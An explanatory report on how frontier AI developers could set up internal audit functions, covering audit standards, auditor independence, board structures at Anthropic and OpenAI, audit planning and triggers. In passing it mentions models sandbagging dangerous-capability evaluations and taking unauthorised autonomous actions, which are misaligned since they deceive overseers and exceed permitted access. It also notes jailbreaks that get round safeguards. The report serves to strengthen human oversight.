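# Internal audit functions for AI developers

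## What internal audit is and why it is proposed for AI developers

An internal audit function is a unit within an organisation that assesses the organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and reports its findings to the board of directors as well as to executives. Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have one. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that frontier AI developers set up such units to examine their safety work. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

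Internal audit dates back to the 1930s, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Its professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), writes its standards, and the current ones took effect in January 2025. The IIA regards an internal audit function as a leading practice but acknowledges that not every organisation must have one.

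### Purpose, position and scope

The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines internal audit as an independent and objective assurance and advisory service that helps an organisation improve its governance, risk management and control processes. A control is any action that management, the board or anyone else takes to manage a risk, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or a review before a product goes on sale. Assurance is a statement meant to raise someone's confidence that such arrangements meet stated criteria, and it can be either limited or reasonable. Auditors who have only read the payment policy and interviewed two managers can give limited assurance at best. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence, such as a year of payment records checked against the policy.

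The chief audit executive heads the function and answers first to the board, usually through its audit committee, a group of directors who also oversee the external financial auditor. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and pays for it. The function can be a single person. It can give advice as well as assurance, provided that it makes no decisions that belong to management.

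A board would want internal audit because most non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from its executives, who may tell the board what they think it would like to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) treats this as a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk while the people who manage the risk hold the information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report and might warn, for example, that the method behind the risk estimates has a flaw.

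### One safety rule in three pairs of hands

Frontier developers already have controls for severe risks, including dangerous-capability evaluations and safety frameworks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities or giving useful instructions for a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links the results of such tests to safeguards and decisions. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the versions that Schuett reviewed, all three developers committed to pause development and deployment if their safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

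These commitments have already had consequences. Gomez and colleagues report that by late 2025, new models had crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the developers' frameworks then called for stronger protections. But the evidence behind these decisions is weak in places. Developers cannot test for every capability, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A pause is also very expensive, so the people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient have a strong reason to conclude that they are.

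Suppose a developer has a rule that nobody inside the company may use a new model until a named executive has signed off on its dangerous-capability results. The rule is there because a model can do harm before any customer sees it, if an employee misuses it, a thief copies it, or the model itself takes harmful actions while running autonomously.

The IIA's Three Lines Model, a widely used scheme for dividing up work on risk, assigns three groups duties related to this rule. The first line is the team that does the work and owns its risks, which here is the team that trains the model. It runs the evaluations, writes up the results, takes them to the executive, and keeps access to the model switched off until the executive signs. If the model causes harm, this team cannot claim that someone else was responsible for safety.

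The second line advises and challenges. A risk team at the same company might help draft the rule, ask why the evaluations cover biology but not cyberattacks, dispute a score just below a threshold, and check sign-offs each week. Its members know the subject and can prevent mistakes, but they are part of management and take part in the decisions they criticise.

Internal audit is the third line. Its auditor would first check whether the rule would work if everyone obeyed it, including whether "use" covers an automated agent that runs the model overnight and whether an engineer can switch on access without the signature. The auditor would then check whether people did obey it. They would use the access logs, rather than the training team's own list, to identify every model that ran inside the company during the past year, and compare each model's date of first use with the date of its signature.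 Suppose the logs show eleven models, of which nine had their signature in time, one got it four days late and one never got it. Auditors call this gap between what the rule required and what happened a finding. The auditor would work out how it came about, hear management's explanation and report to the audit committee.

Signatures alone would not show whether the company had been careful, because all eleven could be in order even if the evaluations behind them were poor. An auditor who wants to say anything about safety therefore also has to look at the quality of the tests.

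Internal auditors must not approve the decisions they audit. Under the 2024 wording of the model, an internal audit function declines to give assurance on any activity for which it is, or recently was, responsible. Auditors who helped clear an AI model for use would be checking their own decision if they audited it a year later. Some of Schuett's suggestions come close to this boundary, such as his proposal that internal auditors could oversee discussions of evaluation results and challenge biased readings of them. This is ordinary audit work if the auditors are observing how the company reaches its decisions, but if it became a regular step in the sign-off, it would be a second-line job and the company would need someone else to audit it.

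The lines describe roles, so a company does not need three separate departments, and decisions do not have to pass through the lines in order. One team, or even one person, can fill both the first and second lines. Outside assurance providers, such as regulators and external auditors, are separate from all three. The model was originally called the "Three Lines of Defense"; the IIA (2020) revised it as the Three Lines Model and issued a further revision in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), an accounting firm's summary, reports that the latest revision keeps the core structure and reaffirms that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards for the internal audit function's independence. The model has critics, but most listed companies have adopted it, and it is especially common in finance.

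### Activities that resemble it

AI researchers often use "internal audit" for any audit that insiders carry out, which causes confusion. Schuett cites work by Raji and colleagues from 2020 as an example of this looser use. Such an audit can examine a model, an application or a governance structure, and it need not cover the company's risk management. An engineer who checks a colleague's model for bias and tells the head of product has carried out an internal audit only in the loose sense. The stricter sense requires a standing mandate to examine risk management, independence from senior management and a direct line to the board. Without these, directors would depend on executives for information as much as before.

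Employment does not decide the matter either. A company can hire an outside firm to supply its entire internal audit function, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024. Some researchers draw the line elsewhere again and ask whether the auditor has a contract with the company. On that usage even METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor. (METR does not regard itself as an auditor of any kind.)

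A red team attacks a model or a security system to find out how it fails. Given the invented rule, it would try to get the unsigned model running. An internal auditor might commission that attack, and would then examine whether the company reliably finds such weaknesses and what it does about them. The distinction is less clear for teams such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which has a mandate to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. Schuett points to its work as a model for what technically skilled internal auditors might do. Such work is valuable, but it is internal audit only if the people doing it also have the third line's independence and report to the board.

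Compliance teams are harder to tell apart from internal audit, because they also check whether staff follow rules and some report directly to the board. The IIA says that second-line teams such as compliance are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their support and challenge feed into management's decisions. A compliance officer who reminds the training team to get its signature, and holds back the launch when it is missing, is helping to operate the rule. The internal auditor later tests whether those reminders and refusals worked.

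An external financial auditor, such as KPMG or EY, instead examines whether a company has prepared its financial statements in line with a recognised accounting standard. It could approve an AI developer's accounts without learning that the sign-off rule exists.

Finally, an outside model evaluator tests the model. METR, for example, might give a model a list of realistic autonomous tasks and report how many it completes. That result could be more trustworthy than the developer's own and would be useful to an internal auditor, but it does not show whether the executive saw it before staff began to use the model. Even an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, is not part of the company's own governance, whereas an internal audit function is.

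### Where the proposal comes from

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published the first version of his paper in 2023 and revised it in 2024 for the journal *Risk Analysis*. He argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function in the strict sense. Such a function could find ineffective risk management practices, give the board a more accurate picture and offer whistleblowers someone to turn to. He acknowledges that it would slow decisions down, that senior management could capture it, and that much would depend on the people in it. Still, he calls it an "obvious first step" that developers should not skip.

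Schuett had little to build on, because most earlier writing on internal audit and AI was about auditors using AI as a tool. The IIA had published a three-part AI auditing framework in 2017 and 2018, but he found its passages on internal audit short and somewhat outdated. He brought an established part of corporate governance into a debate that had focused on evaluating models. Based on public information at the time, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He left open how a developer should set one up and what it would do from day to day.

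Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the London organisation Arcadia Impact, took up that practical question in December 2025. They consider which risks the auditors should cover, who should employ them, how often they should audit and what information they should be allowed to see. They conclude that tests of the model give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, while audits of the surrounding systems and of governance give broader assurance that lasts longer. They favour an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay inside the company.

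By then there was also a regulatory reason to consider internal audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Developers can choose who does this assessment, and Gomez and colleagues suggest internal audit as one option. Outside organisations already test particular capabilities and safeguards, and security certificates cover some other claims. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance on a developer's governance as a whole or on its compliance with its own safety framework, and they see this as a gap internal audit could fill.

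Both papers reason from professional standards and experience in other industries. Neither could study an internal audit of safety at a frontier developer, so they argue for trying the idea but do not measure its effects. Only Gomez and colleagues introduce internal audit as "a management function", though they also describe it as independent and reporting directly to the board. It cannot be a management function on the IIA's account, because the IIA defines the third line by its independence from management. Taken literally, the phrase would allow a company to have the auditor of the sign-off rule report to the executive who signs.

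## Independence and reporting to the board

An executive who should have signed off on a model will not welcome an audit finding that staff used it without that approval. If that executive can cut the audit budget, tone down the report or block the auditor's next pay rise, the board may never learn what happened.

Independence and objectivity are meant to keep internal audits free of bias. An audit unit is independent when nothing about its position prevents it from doing its work without bias. Objectivity is an unbiased attitude in the individual auditor. A company can have either without the other. A unit that reports directly to the board may still send someone to audit work they designed themselves, and a scrupulous auditor may work in a unit whose budget depends on the people it audits.

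### The rules on independence

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the chief audit executive to draft a charter and the board to approve it. The charter sets out the audit unit's mandate, scope, place in the company and reporting lines. It should also cover how auditors get unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises. At an AI developer, the data and records would have to include access logs and raw evaluation results. If the charter mentioned only financial controls, a research team could refuse to hand them over.

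The chief audit executive has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board, which has powers over the audit plan, the budget and the chief audit executive's job. The administrative line covers everyday matters such as expenses and personnel procedures, and usually runs to a member of management. The IIA considers it best for this to be the chief executive, because that gives the auditor enough standing to challenge other executives. It also warns auditors against auditing activities run by the executive they report to. For example, a chief audit executive who reports to the finance chief should not audit the treasury department if the finance chief runs it.

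That warning leaves out the chief executive. This is reasonable in most companies, where chief executives seldom run the audited activity themselves, but at a frontier developer they may personally make the most important safety decisions. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An auditor there who followed the IIA's advice would report administratively to the person whose decision they were auditing.

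The board also has less control over the chief audit executive's pay than over their dismissal. Under the Standards, it only gives senior management input on their pay and performance review. A chief executive who could not dismiss a troublesome auditor could still give them a poor review and a small bonus. A developer can adopt a stricter rule in its charter that has the audit committee set the pay, and there is a good case for doing so where the chief executive signs off on models.

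The board and the chief audit executive should meet without management at least once a year, and the Institute of Internal Auditors regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. The chief audit executive should normally tell senior management about these conversations, unless they concern misconduct by one of its members. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit unit is independent and report any incident that may have compromised its independence. Such incidents include pressure to change a finding, a budget cut that leaves the unit unable to do its job, and slow answers to requests for information. For example, if a research lead took six weeks to produce access logs and the model launched in the fifth week, the chief audit executive should report the delay to the board even if the logs showed no problems.

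Outside assessors should periodically examine the internal audit function, and they have particular reason to check how far the board controls it. The Standards call the board's powers "essential conditions", but the chief audit executive, the board and senior management can agree that one of them is unnecessary if they document why and what will replace it. A chief audit executive who disagrees can conclude that the function does not conform to the Standards, and should make the record of the dispute available to the outside assessor. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow the Standards even if only one lets its board decide whether to dismiss the chief audit executive, and an outsider would need to read their charters to tell them apart.

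### Who could protect an auditor from the chief executive

These rules assume a board that can overrule the chief executive. At the leading AI developers, several bodies share that power.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes how a trust and the founders divide control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of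 the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

An internal auditor in conflict with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would go first to the audit committee. The founders' voting control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors but not from the requirement to have an independent audit committee. Appealing to the full board would be less comfortable, because its chair is Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The IIA advises taking an ethical concern about the chair to the entire board. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the board had only six members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had filled three of its four seats, that the other three directors were not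 trust appointees, and that the chief executive could break a tie. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on whether to remove an auditor he wanted gone.

The trust could replace directors who let this happen. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it has no authority over daily management or strategy. It therefore works mainly through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives. It also has to find out in time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business or its organisation, but removing the head of a small audit unit would not obviously qualify. The charter could close this gap by requiring the board to notify the trustees, or even get their consent, before it removes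 the chief audit executive. The Standards allow this, because in a company with several governing bodies "board" can mean more than one of them.

How much protection the trust would offer is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could raise questions about the trustees' independence. For an auditor, the most serious of these objections is that the trust can be overruled. The lack of a safety focus matters less, because trustees do not need to understand dangerous-capability evaluations to see that a chief executive is trying to remove someone over an unwelcome report.

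Since October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove every director of the OpenAI company, in which it holds a 26% stake. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee is therefore an obvious place for internal auditors to report that a model is about to be released without proper tests.

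However, the committee's power to stop a model does not let it prevent an auditor's dismissal, which the company's own board would normally decide. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which helps to shield his judgement from commercial pressure but also leaves him without a vote on the dismissal. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer and cannot vote there either. The foundation could replace the company's directors, but many people sit on both boards, so an auditor who appealed from one to the other would be appealing to some of the same people. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Formal powers can also fail when used, as in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief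 executive and he was back within days. A charter that required the committee's consent before the company removed its chief audit executive would give a veto to a body with some distance from the business.

Independence is in some ways easiest to achieve at a laboratory inside a listed parent, such as Google DeepMind inside Alphabet. If the auditors work for the parent and report to its audit committee, the head of the laboratory does not control their pay, budget or careers. The parent would lose this advantage if it placed an audit chief inside the laboratory who answered only to the laboratory's head. The auditors are about as independent of the parent's own chief executive as auditors at any other company. They also have many other things to audit. Even if nobody interferes with their work, a committee that oversees advertising, cloud computing and tax may give AI safety only a few weeks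 a year.

### Shares, former colleagues and promotion

Auditors in an independent unit can still have a financial stake in what they audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns that investments and other financial ties can create conflicts of interest. It also asks chief audit executives to guard against pay schemes that could bias their staff, such as bonuses tied to the revenue growth of the activity under audit. Shares in the auditor's own employer raise a similar problem, and at an AI company they can make up much of an employee's wealth. An auditor with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if their report delayed a release and the share price fell by 5%. A catastrophe would also lower the share price, but the auditor would lose money from a delay immediately, while the catastrophe might never happen or might mostly harm outsiders.

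The obvious remedy is to pay auditors in cash rather than shares. Anthropic accepted the same principle when it designed its trust. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements should insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Recruiting auditors on these terms is difficult, however, because a cash salary has to compete with the shares the same person could earn on the research team.

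The people best able to audit dangerous-capability evaluations are often those who build them, but recruiting them as internal auditors can compromise objectivity. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity if they give assurance on anything they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who designed a developer's biology tests and moved to internal audit in March therefore could not give assurance on those tests until at least the following March. They could immediately start auditing security controls that another team runs. They could also advise on the biology tests if they disclosed their earlier role before taking on the work.

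Twelve months may be too short. If the developer still uses the same tests the following March, the engineer would be assessing their own work, however long ago they left the team. A better rule would bar auditors from assessing any test they designed for as long as the company relies on it. In a small unit, this could leave nobody who both understands the tests and is allowed to audit them, so the company would have to bring in someone from outside.

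Some internal auditors hope to move into management. Many companies encourage this by using internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees spend a few years before promotion. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) report in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* that over half of companies with an internal audit function use it this way. They found that external auditors regard internal auditors in such units as less objective and are therefore less willing to rely on their work. This finding concerns reputation and does not establish that the internal auditors are lenient toward their future bosses.

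In an experiment by Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction*, internal auditors in a unit used as a training ground for management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted when they reported to senior management than when they reported to the audit committee. Auditors in such a unit also made investment recommendations more favourable to management than auditors outside one did.

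Rotating future managers through internal audit also has benefits. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The value to management of using the internal audit function*, found in a survey and an experiment that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors in a unit used as a training ground, mainly because they think these auditors have more natural ability. At an AI developer, a researcher might well listen more readily to an auditor who is likely to run a research team one day. But letting that auditor audit the executive who will decide on the promotion is risky. A developer could keep the rotation for junior staff and rule it out for the chief audit executive, whose next job should not depend on anyone they have audited.

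### What happens when auditors report to the board

Some research Schuett cites suggests that senior management can capture an internal audit function even when its formal reporting line is in order.

For *Internal auditors' roles*, Roussy (2013) conducted 42 in-depth interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. The auditors saw their main duty as serving the organisation and its top manager, whom they put ahead of the members of the audit committee. Roussy describes them as helpers and protectors who at times shielded the top manager or kept secrets. They had also developed a flexible idea of their own position, which she calls "grey independence". Such interviews can show how auditors think about their job but not how common the attitude is, and public bodies in one province may differ a good deal from a technology company with shareholders.

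Chief audit executives can also manage what the audit committee sees. In *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) interviewed chief audit executives and other experienced internal auditors about the chief's yearly account to the committee, and examined the techniques chiefs use to make a good impression. The danger is that chiefs, who should correct management's flattering account of the company, give the committee a flattering account of the audit work.

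Auditors also have a practical reason to stay on good terms with the people they audit. Guénin-Paracini et al. argued in 2015 that an audit runs smoothly only if those people want to cooperate. Auditors therefore work at the relationship, which can make them less willing to be firm later. Guénin-Paracini et al. doubt that official independence rules can do much about this. They studied audit teams in general, not internal audit functions in particular, but the effect should be at least as strong for an auditor who needs a research team to explain its code and will work with the same people for years.

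*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) contains the most awkward result for supporters of board reporting. In its experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They felt more personally threatened when they had to tell the committee about a high risk, and they toned the news down. The direct line to the board made them less frank, when it should have made them franker. Auditors in the experiment by Hoos and colleagues also unexpectedly gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management.

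This does not mean that auditors should report to management instead. Suppose an auditor privately rates a risk at eight out of ten, and would tell the head of safety eight but the audit committee six. Six is too low, but if the auditor reported only to the head of safety, the committee would get whatever the head of safety chose to pass on, which might be three or nothing. Norman and colleagues compared what auditors write for two different readers, so their result does not show how much of a franker report to management would have reached the board.

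The finding on risk ratings by Hoos and colleagues also supports the direct line, in the situation where capture is most likely. Auditors who hoped for promotion leaned towards management's preferences when they reported to management, and the audit committee weakened this tendency. A direct line also helps in a crisis, because an auditor who discovers something serious can go over an executive's head. WorldCom's internal auditors did this in 2002, when they reported a huge accounting fraud to the audit committee.

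The experiments are nevertheless evidence against relying on the reporting line alone. If auditors soften their ratings because they fear the consequences of alarming the board, the directors have to make those consequences less frightening. They can ask in the private meetings what the auditor left out of the written report and which findings management disputed. They can also ask for the evidence along with the rating, since a list of eleven models and their sign-off dates is harder to slant than a judgement that the risk is "moderate".

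## What the auditors would examine, and how often

A frontier AI developer has many more activities that affect safety than a small audit team can examine in a year. Even an independent team would serve the board badly if it spent its time on things unlikely to go wrong.

### Building the audit plan

Auditors usually begin with an audit universe, a list of everything in the organisation that they could audit. Each item is an auditable unit, such as a department, a process, a computer system or a supplier whose contract allows audits. Some organisations compare the list with their staff records to make sure it is complete, as the IIA notes in *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025). An AI developer would need a further check, because an automated agent that runs an unreleased model does not appear in staff records.

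The IIA's Standards do not explicitly require a written audit universe, meaning a list of everything that could be audited. The accounting firm PwC suggests in *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* that auditors could instead compare their plan with the company's existing list of risks. That saves work, but it misses any risk that management has overlooked, so a frontier developer should draw up the full list.

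Gomez and colleagues identify units to audit by tracing how a harm could occur. Suppose a criminal wants to use the company's model for a catastrophic cyberattack. Before release, the company's evaluations could reveal the model's hacking ability, and the people deciding on the release could take that into account. After release, automated filters called classifiers could block dangerous answers, monitoring could detect the criminal's account, and the incident team could shut it down. Each of these steps becomes a unit. Some, such as incident response, protect against many different harms, which is a good reason to audit them early.

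The auditors then rate each unit by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. They estimate both the inherent risk, which is the risk without any controls, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with controls in place. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has a very high inherent risk, but the residual risk may be moderate if the company guards the files well. Plans normally prioritize the highest residual risks. However, a low residual rating assumes that the controls work, and perhaps nobody has tested them. Auditors without test results should rate a unit's residual risk close to its inherent risk.

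Standard rating scales also need adapting. In one of the IIA's examples, any loss above $25 million gets the top score for financial impact. On that scale, an outage that cost a large developer $30 million would get the same score as a pandemic that someone started using its model. A frontier developer needs a scale that goes much higher and counts harm to people outside the company.

The chief audit executive does not have to follow the ranking strictly and also considers how long ago each unit was last audited, what the board has asked for and who else is already checking. Gomez and colleagues find that companies' internal use of unreleased models gets little outside scrutiny. Yet their appendix includes an illustrative risk register in which internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8, while theft of the weights scores 15. An auditor using only these scores would leave internal use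 until last, although an internal audit might add the most there.

Senior managers comment on the draft plan before it goes to the board for approval. They may know of upcoming changes that the auditors have missed, but they may also try to talk the auditors out of an awkward engagement (a single assignment). The chief audit executive must tell the board if the plan leaves out a high-risk area and explain why. Directors could also ask which engagements management wanted to drop.

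The Standards require a risk assessment at least once a year, and the chief audit executive must update the plan when the company or its risks change. The board must approve significant changes. Updating the plan takes far fewer resources than doing more audits, because it mainly takes up the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues regard an annual plan with periodic updates, for example every quarter, as the minimum for a frontier developer.

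### A sample audit universe

The table divides a developer's safety work into twenty units across eight areas. The numbers are invented. A real audit universe would also include finance, tax and perhaps safety culture.

| Area | Units | A question the auditors might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 4 | Can the tests still tell a dangerous model from a safe one? |
| Safeguards against misuse | 3 | Do the classifiers cover every route by which people reach a model? |
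| Security of model weights | 3 | Who could copy the weights, and would anyone notice? |
| Internal use of unreleased models | 3 | Did anyone use a model before its sign-off? |
| Incident response | 2 | How long do incidents last before someone discovers them? |
| Release decisions | 2 | Did the decision-maker see the unfavourable results? |
| Compliance with the safety framework | 2 | Did the company meet the rules in force at the time? |
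| Public safety claims | 1 | Does the evidence support what the company published? |

Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, illustrates why these areas need attention. The security blog rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure further progress. An auditor who checked only that staff had run these tests would miss this problem.

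The Risk Report also disclosed an internal model Anthropic calls "Model 2". According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), it appears more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model line, and the company does not plan to release it. An audit universe that listed only products would leave out what may be the company's most capable model.

Another disclosure shows why it helps to split incident response into two units. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that an access path to some of Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An auditor who looked only at containment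 would have judged the response favorably and missed the weeks it took the company to notice the problem.

### Three levels of audit

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit covers the model and the tests and safeguards applied to it, for example whether classifiers withstand attacks. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who makes decisions, what information they use, whether they follow the safety framework, and whether the company's public statements are accurate.

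Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. They require scarce specialists, secure access to the model and repeated testing. Their findings also become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and companies keep replacing their models. Developers that already bring in outside evaluators have much of the equipment and routine, so the audits add less cost. Even a perfect model-level audit would not show whether a thief could steal the weights.

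System-level audits fall in the middle on cost and on how long their findings stay valid. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work, and a company changes its logging or access controls less often than its models. These audits can show whether the company would notice a successful jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance-level audits rely mainly on interviews, documents and step-by-step walkthroughs of a process. Gomez and colleagues consider them the cheapest kind and expect their findings to stay valid longest, because companies seldom change who has authority over what. Both rankings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurements.

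Model-level findings can matter for longer than the ranking suggests, because developers reuse results. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) says the company judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 to be below its higher risk thresholds because the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached them. The company applied the same reasoning to Claude Haiku 5.5 for automated AI research. An error in the assessment of Opus 5.5 could therefore have affected two more releases. A team with time for only one model-level engagement should choose an evaluation that other decisions depend on.

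Governance audits are almost certainly the cheapest, but their findings probably don't last the longest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and *Version 3.4* followed on 8 July. Between those versions, on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. A governance audit completed in March would have been out of date on both points within two months.

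A more serious objection is that governance audits can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues themselves cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017, causing a large data breach.

Anthropic's Risk Report contains a more recent example. The company failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, as rud.is points out, and The Next Web's headline figure is 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters. Auditors who interviewed executives during those months might well have found a clear policy and a responsible manager, but nobody could have told them about a gap the company had not discovered. A system-level audit would have had a better chance of finding it, because it could have compared every route into the models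 with the routes where the classifiers were running.

Gomez and colleagues accept that governance audits are not enough on their own, and also consider audits that combine all three levels. These cost the most in total, although the auditors can use some of the same evidence for each level. A small team could instead include at least one technical check in every governance audit. For example, if an executive approved a release because classifiers were in place, the auditors should check whether those classifiers were actually running.

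### What six auditors could cover

A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year before subtracting holidays, training and meetings. If these leave 1,500 hours for audit work, a developer with six auditors who work only on safety has 9,000 audit hours a year. The six don't include the chief audit executive, whose job is mostly management. If the auditors hold back a fifth of their hours for unplanned work, 7,200 remain.

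Suppose also that each engagement takes 900 hours. This is close to the sample plan in Gomez and colleagues, which allows 100 days for an audit of cyber evaluations, or 800 hours at eight hours a day. The team can then complete eight engagements a year and cover all twenty units once in two and a half years.

AI developers release models much faster than that. Anthropic's *Release notes* list eight model launches between 5 February and 1 September 2026, or about one every 30 days. Some were smaller, cheaper models, but the company still had to assess their risks. At this pace, it would launch about thirty models while the auditors worked through their list once. Other companies are also releasing more often. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 23 flagship releases from seven developers in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 24 in all of 2025.

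If the six auditors worked in pairs, each engagement would also last about four and a half months, and Anthropic would launch four or five models in that time. A report on a single model might reach the board after that model already had a successor, so the auditors would do better to examine the process that all models go through, using several recent launches as their sample.

The developer could hire more auditors, but it would need fifteen to audit all twenty units every year. The IIA gives a less demanding example, in which auditors examine high-risk units every 12 to 18 months, moderate ones every 19 to 24 months, and low-risk ones every 25 to 36 months or not at all. If ten of the twenty units were high-risk, six moderate and four low, even the longest of these intervals would require eleven engagements a year, which would take nine auditors. With fewer, the developer would have to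 tell the board which units it was leaving out.

### Annual, quarterly and continuous audits

Annual audits are the norm for high-risk units. They suit areas that change slowly, and the audited teams can prepare for them. But a developer can reorganise its safety teams or greatly increase its use of automated agents within a few months, and an annual audit might not detect the effects until the following year.

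Quarterly audits keep findings more current but require a lot of work. Auditing a single unit at full depth every quarter would use four of the team's eight engagements. The audited staff would also have to sit through interviews and find documents four times a year, which would take time from their safety work. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend this frequency mainly for the highest-risk areas and after serious incidents, when auditors need to check that a repair is still working several months later.

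Public claims about safety need a different audit schedule. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Full audits of up to four reports a year could take half of the team's planned hours. It would be more practical to check a few important claims in each report before publication, choosing different ones each time.

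In continuous auditing, software checks controls automatically. For example, a program could test the sign-off rule for new models by comparing the access logs with the signatures every night. The auditors would learn of a breach the next morning, and the research team would not have to answer another request for records. This works best for system-level controls that leave clear digital traces. It cannot determine whether an evaluation was any good. Someone also has to build the program, protect the sensitive data it collects and check that it works.

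The research team should not rely on the auditors' nightly alert to stop unauthorised use, because the auditors would then be operating the control. Management should have its own alert, and the auditors should use theirs to test it.

### Events that should trigger an audit

Some events cannot wait for the next scheduled audit. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. If a rapid review took 450 hours, half as long as a full engagement, the 1,800 hours that the six auditors hold back would pay for four a year. The board should agree in advance which events call for one, so that the executives involved cannot decide that their own incident was too minor. A reasonable list would include the following:

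- A model takes unauthorised actions on real computer systems.
- Staff discover that a safeguard was switched off or never covered some users.
- A model crosses a capability threshold or performs far better than expected.
- Someone uses or releases a model without the required sign-off.
- Someone steals model weights or comes close to doing so.
- The company withdraws a model after release.
- The company changes its safety framework substantially or reorganises the teams that apply it.

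A trigger need not always lead to a full rapid review. After a change to the safety framework, for example, the chief audit executive might only need to revise the plan.

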